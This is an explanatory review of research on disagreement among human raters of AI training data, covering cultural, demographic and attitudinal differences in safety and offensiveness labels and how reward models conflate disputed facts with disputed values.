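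Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, randomly assigned definitions of bias to 354 Americans, who each rated six news articles on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Definitions made less difference to ratings of political bias, where the largest gap was 0.19 points. The researchers report that effects of raters' political orientation stayed within 0.10 points in either direction.

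Politics may still have mattered. If the limit applies to each step on the eight-point political scale, as is normal in this kind of analysis, raters at opposite ends could differ by up to 0.7 points. The articles also came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, so opposite partisan leanings could cancel out in the average, as they can in a discernment score. The experiment is good evidence that the definition changes labels, but weaker evidence that the definition matters more than identity.

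### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of these studies compared different people. Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked for cases in which one person rated the same or very similar content differently. They distinguish four types of response.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Typical sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion but answers anyway | Ratings of the same item change over time |
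| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings change with the wording |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or reads a term differently | Ratings make no sense for the item, or groups use a question differently |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Ratings are mostly stable |

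The first analysis used PRISM, a dataset in which people score model answers out of 100. In 136 of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have had a good reason to change the score. The strictest comparison left 44 pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same.

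Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could be read as either balanced or evasive.

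The classification relied heavily on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content. For example, one rater scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) at 89 points one time and 15 another. The researchers call this a non-attitude, but the rater may not have known whether the answer was true and guessed differently each time. In that case, a "cannot tell" option would be more useful than removing the rater.

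In the dataset described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for much the same thing in different words, and 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a near-equivalent. These differences show that judgments of harm are unstable, but because the ratings depend on values as well as facts, they don't show how much of the instability concerns the facts.

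To compare raters across the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within one theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for, say, self-harm requests are no more alike than their scores for unrelated requests. The more consistent half of raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If the two halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

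Removing inconsistent raters may reverse fewer majority harm labels than the 18.6 percent that Li and colleagues report. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11 percent. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure may combine both comparisons. The researchers also chose mostly borderline requests, whose majority labels change easily, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset.

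A reliable rater can still have a high inconsistency ratio. Suppose one self-harm request asks how to keep someone safe and another asks for a dangerous method. A careful rater might score their harm at 10 and 95, while another rater gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. The careful rater would have the higher ratio. This could help explain why the supposedly consistent raters gave higher harm ratings. So removing raters with high ratios might remove some of the best ones.

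Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in this ratio. By this measure, inconsistency doesn't seem to be concentrated in one cultural or political group, although safety ratings themselves sometimes differ between groups.

### When two groups read "helpful" differently

A question has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group. Two raters who make the same underlying judgment should then have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

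P(answer | judgment, group) = P(answer | judgment)

The vertical bar means "given". If the equation fails for a particular question, psychologists call this differential item functioning.

Suppose a user's dog has died and she asks an AI model whether she may bury it in her garden. Answer A explains the law correctly but coldly. Answer B is kind but doesn't mention the law. Raters in group 1 take "helpful" to mean informative, and those in group 2 take it to mean supportive. The table gives invented percentages of raters who say yes to three questions.

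| Question | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it give the information she asked for? | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Does it show concern for her? | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Is it helpful? | 85% | 25% | 20% | 80% |

The two groups agree about what each answer contains but disagree sharply about which answers are helpful. Comparing overall averages would miss this disagreement, because both groups call an average of 52.5 percent of the answers helpful.

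A test for differential item functioning compares raters who gave the same answers to the other questions. One common method is logistic regression, which in this case could take the form:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁I + b₂S + b₃G + b₄(G × I) + b₅(G × S)

P is the probability that a rater calls the answer helpful. I is 1 if she found it informative, S is 1 if she found it supportive, and G is 1 if she belongs to group 2; otherwise each is 0. If both groups use "helpful" in the same way, b₃, b₄ and b₅ should all be close to zero. In this example, b₄ would be negative and b₅ positive, because group 2 gives less weight to information and more weight to support.

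Asking each group the same question again would not reveal this, because group 1 would keep choosing answer A and group 2 would keep choosing B. AI raters present a similar problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the tweets from the layout experiment. Median agreement beyond chance was 0.91 out of 1 when the researchers repeated the same task, but 0.76 when they changed the layout.

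A positive test doesn't show why the groups differ. They may define "helpful" differently, or they may agree that it means "meets the user's needs" but disagree about whether a grieving person needs information more than comfort. The second would be a value gap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, which could help separate these explanations. Giving raters a new definition may not be enough, because they can interpret its words differently too.

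The test also needs answers to several questions about each item, not just a single choice between two answers. Some hate-speech research comes closer to this. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses 50,070 comments for which 11,143 people answered ten questions, including whether a comment was insulting, dehumanizing or violent. An earlier analysis of these data, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), separately estimates how hateful each comment is, where each question falls on the scale, and how severe each rater is. Researchers could use such estimates to check whether a group answers a particular question differently than its general severity would predict.

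In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) asked 170 people for detailed judgments of posts, such as whether a post encouraged violence or described others as inferior. They then used factor analysis to study differences by age and personality. This method can test whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in each group. But the survey used only one hateful post and one neutral post, which is too few to show how the questions work across different kinds of content.

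All of these methods need some questions that both groups understand in the same way. For the protest video, a researcher might match raters who gave the same answer about whether anyone was turned away, and then compare their use of "blocked". If the raters also disagree about whether the woman behind the banner was turned away, matching on that answer would hide part of the perception gap.

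## Group differences in labels of offensive and unsafe content

Developers also ask raters whether a comment is offensive or whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Like "threatening", the words "offensive" and "safe" mix description with evaluation. Two groups may give different labels because they disagree about the description or the evaluation, but most studies record only the final label.

### Racial attitudes and toxic posts

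In *Annotators with Attitudes*, an early study of raters' beliefs, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but insulted nobody. After rating the posts, participants answered questions about their own attitudes. On the scale for racist beliefs, people score high if they deny that racial inequality exists or resent racial minorities.

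The table shows how strongly these attitudes correlated with the ratings, where 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| Rater's outlook | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −.51 | −.57 | .09 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −.37 | −.44 | .08 (borderline) | .17 |
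| Traditional values | −.21 | −.24 | Not significant | .25 |

Raters' attitudes mattered more than their race. On average, Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters scored them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts or how offensive they found African American English. A developer who balanced a panel by race alone could still get quite different labels depending on the raters' beliefs.

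Each correlation uses a rater's average over five posts, which removes some of the noise, so the correlations would be weaker for single labels. In a second study, set up more like an ordinary labeling project, 173 raters judged 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with stronger racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist, though some of these posts also contained vulgar words.

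For the anti-Black posts, the study's results don't show whether raters disagreed because they perceived the posts differently or because they held different values. The writer of one post says he doesn't get government benefits just for being white. A rater who believes that Black people do get benefits for being Black may see this as a fair complaint, while one who knows of no such benefits sees a false stereotype. These two raters disagree about a fact, but another may recognize the stereotype and not mind it. The study's scale for racist beliefs doesn't distinguish between these raters because it combines a factual belief about inequality with resentment.

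The swearing posts are easier to interpret. In one, someone swears about mosquito bites on his foot. Hardly anyone could misunderstand that, so traditional raters probably found it more offensive because they object more to swearing, which is a difference in values. They might also use the word "offensive" more readily.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

Sap and colleagues studied only Americans. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each participant rated 40 English-language social media comments, five of them quality checks, from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive).

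Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China and its neighbors (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The regional differences remained when the researchers accounted separately for age, gender and socioeconomic status. They also remained when the researchers excluded the Chinese participants, who gave unusually low ratings and included an unusually large share of people aged 30 to 50.

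These differences are statistically reliable but small. The widest gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations of individual ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for country and 0.7 percent for region, so two people from Cairo could easily disagree more than the average Egyptian and the average Australian do.

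Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and strongly impolite or hurtful words meant to insult a person or group. The regional differences were somewhat smaller among these participants but still significant. So the lack of a shared definition doesn't seem to be the main cause of these differences, although groups may have interpreted the definition differently.

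To test whether moral values explained the regional differences, Davani and colleagues asked participants 36 questions about six moral concerns after the rating task. Care (not hurting people physically or emotionally) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) partly accounted for the differences. The strength of each concern varied by region and was associated with offensiveness ratings. The estimated indirect effects were only 0.034 for care and 0.007 for purity, so most of the regional variation seems to have other causes.

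Individuals' values also mattered within countries. Someone who scored one point above the national average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. The national averages had no significant effect, and the researchers conclude that individual values matter more than national ones. But an effect of national averages is hard to detect with 21 countries, and the estimate for care was larger at the national level (0.27) than at the individual level.

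This study measured values directly, so it comes closer than most to demonstrating a value gap. But it does so for only a small part of the regional difference, and even that part isn't certain. Participants answered the moral questions after reading dozens of comments, which may have affected their answers. People who worry more about harm may also expect a given comment to hurt more readers, which is a factual prediction. The rest of the regional difference could be a perception gap, a value gap or both. All participants said they read English well, but those who learned it as a second language might still have missed a joke or an insult.

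### Ratings of chatbots and generated images

For *DICES*, a chatbot safety dataset, raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Most labeling tasks use three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), but the researchers used far more to compare groups on the same items. One part of the dataset, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with about 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The other, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, all judged by the same 123 American raters. The researchers later excluded 19 of these raters for careless work.

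Raters answered separate questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy. For misinformation, they judged whether the conversation contains theories that are demonstrably false or outdated, which is a factual label. The overall safety question combines most of these concerns. *SimBench* (2025) reprints its wording, which covers whether the chatbot's last response seems unsafe for any reason, including violence, unsafe advice, stereotypes and false claims. If an Indian rater answers "yes" and an American answers "no", they could disagree about whether a claim is true or about how bad a stereotype is, and the overall label doesn't distinguish between the two. Comparing the two countries' answers to the misinformation question would be a better test for a perception gap.

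Aroyo and colleagues also measured how much raters agreed within each ethnic group of DICES-350, though this does not show whether the groups chose different labels. The ranking of the groups depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most on a measure of reliability, but white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. This can happen when one group calls nearly everything safe, because most of its raters then give the same answer even if they agree little more than they would by chance.

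In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated 1,000 generated images together with the prompts that produced them. The raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The researchers favored images on which trained safety raters had disagreed, so the dataset probably contains more disagreement than a sample of ordinary image requests would.

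For each image, raters said how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows how often a rater from one group would give a higher harm score than a rater from the other. Fifty percent means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women higher than men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters higher than white raters | 57% | 53% |
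| Generation Z higher than Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The second question is factual, because raters had to predict how other people would react. The differences in the right-hand column therefore suggest a small perception gap. But raters may have meant different people by "others", or may have assumed that others feel as they do.

The larger differences in the middle column may not reflect different values either. A Black rater who says a racist image harms her and a white rater who says it doesn't harm him may both be right, because each is describing a personal reaction. As with the raters from Ohio and Jaipur, averaging their answers would produce a label that isn't true for either of them.

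Average differences between groups were modest, but the differences were much larger for some images than for others. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased when the other panel tended to pass them, about 5 or 6 percent of the 450 images in this category.

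### What cultural zone adds to demographics

Saakyan and colleagues analyzed DICES-990, DIVE and the six other datasets that had survived their search of 1,062 records. They published the results in July 2026. Their question was whether a rater's cultural zone helps explain safety ratings once age, gender and, where available, ethnicity are known. They used a multilevel model:

H_ij = β₀ + group terms + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

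- **H_ij** is the rating that rater i gives item j.
- **β₀** is the baseline rating.
- **The group terms** add or subtract an amount for each group the rater belongs to, such as her age group or cultural zone.
- **u_i** is how much harsher or milder rater i is than others in the same groups.
- **v_j** is how much worse item j seems to raters than the average item.
- **ε_ij** is whatever remains, such as a slip or this rater's particular reaction to this item.

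Suppose the baseline is 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A rater's groups add 0.2, she rates 0.3 points lower than her groups would suggest, and the item is 1.5 points worse than average. The model predicts that she will rate it 2.4. If she gives it a 3, the remaining 0.6 is ε. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used a version of the model that predicts the probability of an "unsafe" label.

They began with a base model without group terms, then added demographics, then cultural zone. At each step, they tested whether the larger model fit the ratings significantly better and checked how much the variance of u_i fell. If cultural zone explains some of the differences in harshness between raters, u_i has less to account for and its variance shrinks.

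| Dataset | What raters judged | Does zone improve on demographics? | Change in between-rater variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | Yes | −18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot answers | Yes | −6.5% |
| D3 | Offensiveness of comments | Yes | −4.8% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | Yes | −3.2% |
| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | Yes | −1.1% |
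| PRISM | Safety of chatbot answers | Yes | −1.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | No | −2.1% |
| DIVE | Harm in generated images | No | +0.3% |

D3 comes from Davani and colleagues' study, so it doesn't independently confirm their result. The average reduction across all eight datasets is 4.6 percent, but only 2.7 percent without CulturalFrames. CulturalFrames is hard to interpret because raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. If the image generator produced cruder stereotypes of one country than of another, raters in the first country would look harsher. PRISM has a similar problem because each participant rated their own conversation.

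D3, DICES-990, CREHate and Severity are the best evidence for a cultural difference because people from different countries rated the same items. Across these four, the average reduction in variation between raters is 3.9 percent. The reduction in total variation is smaller, since differences between raters are only part of it. In D3, they account for roughly two fifths of the total, so a 4.8 percent reduction in variation between raters is about 2 percent of all variation.

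DIVE's raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, although they were born in more than ten countries. Adding zone to the base model improved it on DIVE, but adding zone to a model that already included demographics did not, perhaps because ethnicity carried much of the same information as country of birth.

These differences may not come only from values, even though the zones are based on a survey of values. People in different countries also have different news, laws, languages and experience of violence. A rater in Egypt may call a post about a religious minority unsafe because he expects it to lead to an attack, while a rater in Canada may share his values but expect no attack. The model uses only their final ratings, which don't show whether the raters disagree about values or about what the post will lead to.

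### How a small average can hide sharp disagreement

A group difference can be small on average but still decide the label of some items. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, label the same 100 items and agree on 90. On the other 10, 80 percent of group A says "unsafe" but only 20 percent of group B does. The average difference across all 100 items is 6 percentage points.

If raters' overall rates of saying "unsafe" have a standard deviation of 15 points, group membership explains only 4 percent of the variation between them:

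(6/2)² / 15² = 9/225 = 0.04

That is about the size of the effect Saakyan and colleagues found. But if a developer recruits nine raters from group B for every one from group A, only 26 percent of the panel will call the ten disputed items unsafe, and a majority vote will label all ten safe.

The average difference would even be zero if group A were stricter on five of the disputed items and group B were stricter by the same amount on the other five. The multilevel model above would then show no group difference, because its group terms add the same amount to every item. To detect these differences, it would need terms for particular combinations of group and item.

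Saakyan and colleagues looked separately for culturally sensitive items. They grouped countries into four quadrants by whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasized survival or self-expression. An item counted as culturally sensitive if one quadrant would probably call it unsafe and every other quadrant with enough ratings would probably call it safe. A quadrant needed at least three ratings of the item, and where the data allowed, these couldn't all come from one gender, age group or ethnicity.

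One such item was a comment that called something about the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from traditional countries that emphasize self-expression found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular countries that emphasize self-expression did. The researchers start by treating every possible rate of "unsafe" labels as equally likely, then update on the ratings. On these numbers, the probability that most people in the first quadrant would call the comment unsafe is 98.4 percent, and for the second it is 0.2 percent. The probability that the first quadrant would flag the comment and the second would pass it is:

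0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

The item counts as sensitive because this is above 0.5. By this rule, the share of sensitive items was 13.9 percent in DIVE, 13.1 percent in DICES-990, 11.1 percent in CREHate and 10.9 percent in D3, but only 3.0 percent in Severity. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that roughly 10 percent of items would probably pass as safe without adequate cultural representation. In most of these datasets, the quadrant of traditional countries that emphasize survival flagged the most items that no other quadrant flagged. In DICES-990, where India is the only country in that quadrant, Indian raters alone flagged 107 conversations and American raters alone flagged 23.

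The 10 percent figure is a rough estimate, because weak evidence is enough to make an item sensitive. If two of three raters in one quadrant and one of four in another call an item unsafe, the result is 0.56, which passes the threshold, but a single changed answer could bring it below. The rule also flags some items by chance. If people in two quadrants are equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe", and five raters from each judge an item, the rule would flag it about 30 percent of the time, even though the quadrants don't differ. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3 percent.

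For graded ratings, the researchers usually counted anything above "completely safe" as unsafe, which makes items that somebody would flag easier to find. But they excluded items that two quadrants flagged and two passed, so they may have missed some real disagreements. DIVE had the highest share of sensitive items, even though zone did not improve on demographics there. Cultural differences in DIVE might cancel out across images, or many of its sensitive items might be due to chance.

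Even when raters disagree sharply about an item, their labels don't show whether they differ over facts or over values. In CREHate, one post congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality" and grooming. Eleven of fifteen raters from secular countries that emphasize self-expression found it toxic, compared with one of five from secular countries that emphasize survival. The post implies a factual claim, that gay people prey on others. Raters who believe this may regard the post as a warning, while those who know it is false regard it as slander. Others may reject the claim but object less to hostility toward gay people. A researcher would have to ask about the claim and the hostility separately to tell these raters apart.

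### Whether demographics predict an individual's labels

Group averages may still be of little use for predicting an individual rater's labels. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that each member of a group resembles the group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership adds to what a model can learn from a rater's own labels.

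The researchers used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans to train a model with a separate output for each rater. They then added components for groups of raters, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups. If group membership carried useful information, the model with real groups should have outperformed the one with shuffled groups.

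Adding information about annotators' groups did not significantly change the model's score on any group's labels. For men's labels, the model scored 68.0 out of 100 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with shuffled groups. For women's labels, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. The researchers caution that single attributes may be too coarse, since being a man may mean something different for a professor than for someone who left school at sixteen.

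In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual raters' labels on five tasks, including offensiveness and the safety ratings from DICES-350. When the model had already seen other labels by the same raters, a combined description of each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. An arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made little further difference. For raters the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement.

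The improvement for raters the model had already seen came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies her. The model can then predict her labels from how she labeled other items, without learning anything about Asian women, older people or people with doctorates.

In 2026, Zhang and Çöltekin used the same source of toxicity data as the 2023 study but, unlike that study, found that rich combinations of attributes contributed substantially to predicting individual labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best model with demographics scored 0.645 for toxicity and 0.725 for hate speech, compared with 0.486 and 0.415 for a model that used only the text.

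Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the disagreement mainly to the design of the 2023 model. It has a separate output for each rater, which needs many labels from that rater, but most raters had contributed only about 20. The objection is reasonable because a model that learns individuals poorly is a weak test of what group information could add, although one might expect group information to help most when individual data are scarce.

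The two studies also made different comparisons. Orlikowski and colleagues added group information to a model that already had data on individuals, while Zhang and Çöltekin mainly compared demographics with text alone. Both findings could be right, because a rater's earlier labels already reflect any influence her background has. The 2026 model also included political ideology and the importance of religion, which neither study by Orlikowski and colleagues used. Leaving politics out could matter a good deal, since ratings were closely associated with it in Sap and colleagues' study.

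Zhang and Çöltekin's large gains depend heavily on comparison with a weak text-only baseline. They trained this model on majority labels but scored it on individual annotators' labels. It also did unusually badly with the text encoder (the component that turns words into numbers) used for their main results. With another encoder, RoBERTa, it scored 0.613 for toxicity, compared with 0.645 for the best demographic model. For hate speech, the scores were 0.702 and 0.710, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

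The 2026 study also does not rule out that the model used demographics to identify individual raters. Nearly all the raters in its hate-speech test, and about two thirds of those in its toxicity test, had also contributed training labels. With eight or more attributes per person, many raters probably had a unique profile. Zhang and Çöltekin did not shuffle the attributes or test the model only on new raters, either of which would have helped settle the question.

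Demographics also seem to help predict ratings more on some tasks than others. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model that sends each prediction through components chosen partly by the rater's demographics. On the same toxicity data, it beat the alternatives for every demographic group. On DICES-350, where demographics were only weakly related to the ratings, a more ordinary language model did better. The demographic-aware model also learned about individual raters, so its success on toxicity can't be credited to demographics alone.

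On balance, age, gender, race and education seem to be weak predictors of how a particular new rater will label an item. Political and racial attitudes are probably better predictors, at least for content that touches on them. None of these prediction studies can separate a perception gap from a value gap, because their models are trained only on the final labels.

Even if group membership is a poor predictor of individual raters' labels, recruiting from only one group may not be safe. In the example with 100 items, knowing whether a rater belongs to group A or B would raise the accuracy of predictions from 50 to 80 percent on the ten disputed items, but by only 3 percentage points across all 100. A researcher could reasonably call that gain negligible, but a developer who recruited only from group B would still pass ten items that most of group A considers unsafe.

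## Why a reward model cannot tell a disputed fact from a disputed value

A reward model also learns only from raters' final choices. The two summaries of the protest video, A with a blocked entrance and B without one, show how this affects its scores. Suppose all the raters want an accurate summary equally strongly but disagree about what happened.

### One score for two beliefs

Let p be the probability a rater gives to the claim that the protesters blocked the entrance. Let v be how much an accurate summary is worth to her, and count an inaccurate one as worth nothing. On average, summary A is then worth pv to her and summary B is worth (1 − p)v, so the difference is:

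pv − (1 − p)v = v(2p − 1)

In this example, v is 2 for everyone. Group 1 thinks blocking is 75 percent likely, which gives a difference of 1. Group 2 thinks it is 40 percent likely, which gives −0.4. If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, group 1 picks summary A 73 percent of the time and group 2 picks it 40 percent of the time.

The reward model gives each summary a single score, so it has to fit the whole pool's choices at once. If the developer keeps every choice, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that went to summary A.

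| Group 1 | Group 2 | Choices for summary A | r(A) − r(B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 63% | 0.54 |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 20% | 80% | 47% | −0.13 |
| 0% | 100% | 40% | −0.40 |

The video, the beliefs and the values are the same in every row. Only recruitment changes, and it determines which summary the model scores higher. The sign flips when group 1 makes up about 30 percent of the pool. Collecting more labels from the 20/80 pool would estimate the −0.13 more precisely but would not change it, even if the protesters did block the door.

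The gap of zero is also hard to interpret. It could mean that two camps cancel out, as here, that every rater was completely unsure, or that the two summaries are equally good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) similarly distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those where the important difference is hidden. Standard reward modeling treats both as a small difference in quality.

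### One set of choices, many explanations

A developer has to infer raters' reasons from their choices, and different reasons can produce the same choices. Group 1's difference of 1 comes from p = .75 and v = 2. A rater who is certain that the protesters blocked the door (p = 1) but cares half as much about accuracy (v = 1) also has a difference of 1. So does a rater who is barely convinced (p = .6) but cares a great deal (v = 5). All of them pick summary A 73 percent of the time.

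In this simple version, the developer can still learn which side of 50 percent a rater is on, because someone who values accuracy will pick the summary she thinks is more likely to be true. But that holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let a be the cost of choosing summary B when the protesters did block the door, and b the cost of choosing summary A when they did not. The difference then becomes pa − (1 − p)b, and group 2's choices have two quite different explanations:

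| | Probability of blocking | Cost of hiding real blocking | Cost of a false accusation | Difference | Picks summary A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | .75 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Group 2, if it sees different facts | .40 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Group 2, if it has different values | .75 | 1.07 | 4.80 | −0.4 | 40% |

In the last row, group 2 agrees with group 1 about the video but thinks a false accusation is four and a half times as bad as the opposite mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues suggested that raters give this kind of benefit of the doubt when they enforce a rule. A 70/30 pool produces a gap of 0.54 in either case, so a difference in perception and a difference in values can produce exactly the same training data for the reward model.

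The numbers in the last row follow a general method from *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023). The method replaces a person's probability for each possible state of the world with any other probability above zero, then multiplies the value of every outcome in that state by the old probability divided by the new one. Here, 2 × .40/.75 is 1.07 and 2 × .60/.25 is 4.80. The person's choices stay the same because they depend only on the product of probability and value.

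Tsakas illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth twice as much to her in that case, she must think his chance is about 82 percent. Economists usually assume that the value of money doesn't depend on the outcome. Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on that assumption, conceded in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

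In machine learning, too, many reward functions can explain the same behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer what people want from what they do, and finds that both fields face this problem.

A larger reward model would not help, as Xing shows for a slightly different model of the rater. In that model, the log odds of a choice are:

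default + attention × true difference in value

The default covers habits such as preferring a familiar format, and attention is how strongly the true difference affects the choice. For any true values and levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the observed choices perfectly. Without outside information about at least some of these terms, researchers can't use the data to choose between explanations.

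The learned scores also depend on which comparisons the developer collects. In an example based on Xing's, X is the best of three answers. Raters prefer X to Y 60 percent of the time and X to Z 60 percent of the time, but they prefer Y to Z 88 percent of the time because Z's faults are easy to see next to Y. If the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 1.1 for Y, 1.0 for X and 0 for Z. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although raters preferred X in most direct comparisons between the two.

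### Data that could separate the explanations

The most obvious remedy is to ask raters how likely it is that the protesters blocked the entrance. Group 2 would answer 40 percent if it differed on the facts and 75 percent if it differed on values. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) likewise argues that economists should measure expectations directly, as probabilities, because observed choices fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

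Raters may not answer sincerely, however. Researchers can pay them for correct answers, but such a payment is a bet, so it raises the same problem as the insurance policy. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of an economist who wants to know who Democrats and Republicans really think will win the next election. Their bets might also reflect how much they would enjoy the money under each president. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), choices alone cannot show whether this effect exists. The effect is probably tiny when raters are paid a dollar for a correct answer about past unemployment.

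A developer could also add clips in which the facts are clear, some showing a door that protesters have plainly shut and others showing people walking through it freely. If all the raters accept what they see, p is 1 or 0, and their choices depend only on how bad they consider each kind of mistake. Under the perception-gap explanation, group 2 should then choose as group 1 does, picking summary A for 88 percent of the shut-door clips and 12 percent of the open-door clips. Under the value-gap explanation, it should pick summary A for 74 percent of the shut-door clips and less than 1 percent of the open-door clips. This test assumes that raters have the same values whether the footage is clear or unclear, and it would mislead if partisans found reasons to discount even clear footage.

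Tsakas proposes a less direct question. Suppose the paralyzed man has a 50 percent chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial, and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled she doesn't care which treatment he had. A researcher can therefore safely use bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. If she says 60 percent and 20 percent, her overall probability of recovery, q, must satisfy:

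0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5

This gives q = 0.75. Her probability of recovery without the drug is then 0.4 × 0.75/0.5, or 60 percent. A labeling team would need a suitable side question for every disputed item, so the method seems practical only for small checks.

### When comparisons do reveal goals

Mistaken beliefs don't always prevent a learner from discovering what people want. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who compare short clips of a robot's behavior. A viewer judges a clip partly by what happens in it and partly by what she expects to happen next. A chess player who only wants to win may prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, because she expects it to lead to a win. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score each clip as follows:

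score = sum of r(s, a) over the steps shown + V(last state)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and it represents the viewer's goals. V is how well she expects things to go after the clip ends, so it reflects both her goals and her beliefs. The learner estimates r and V together from many comparisons. It can separate them because r applies to every step in the clip, while V applies only to the last state.

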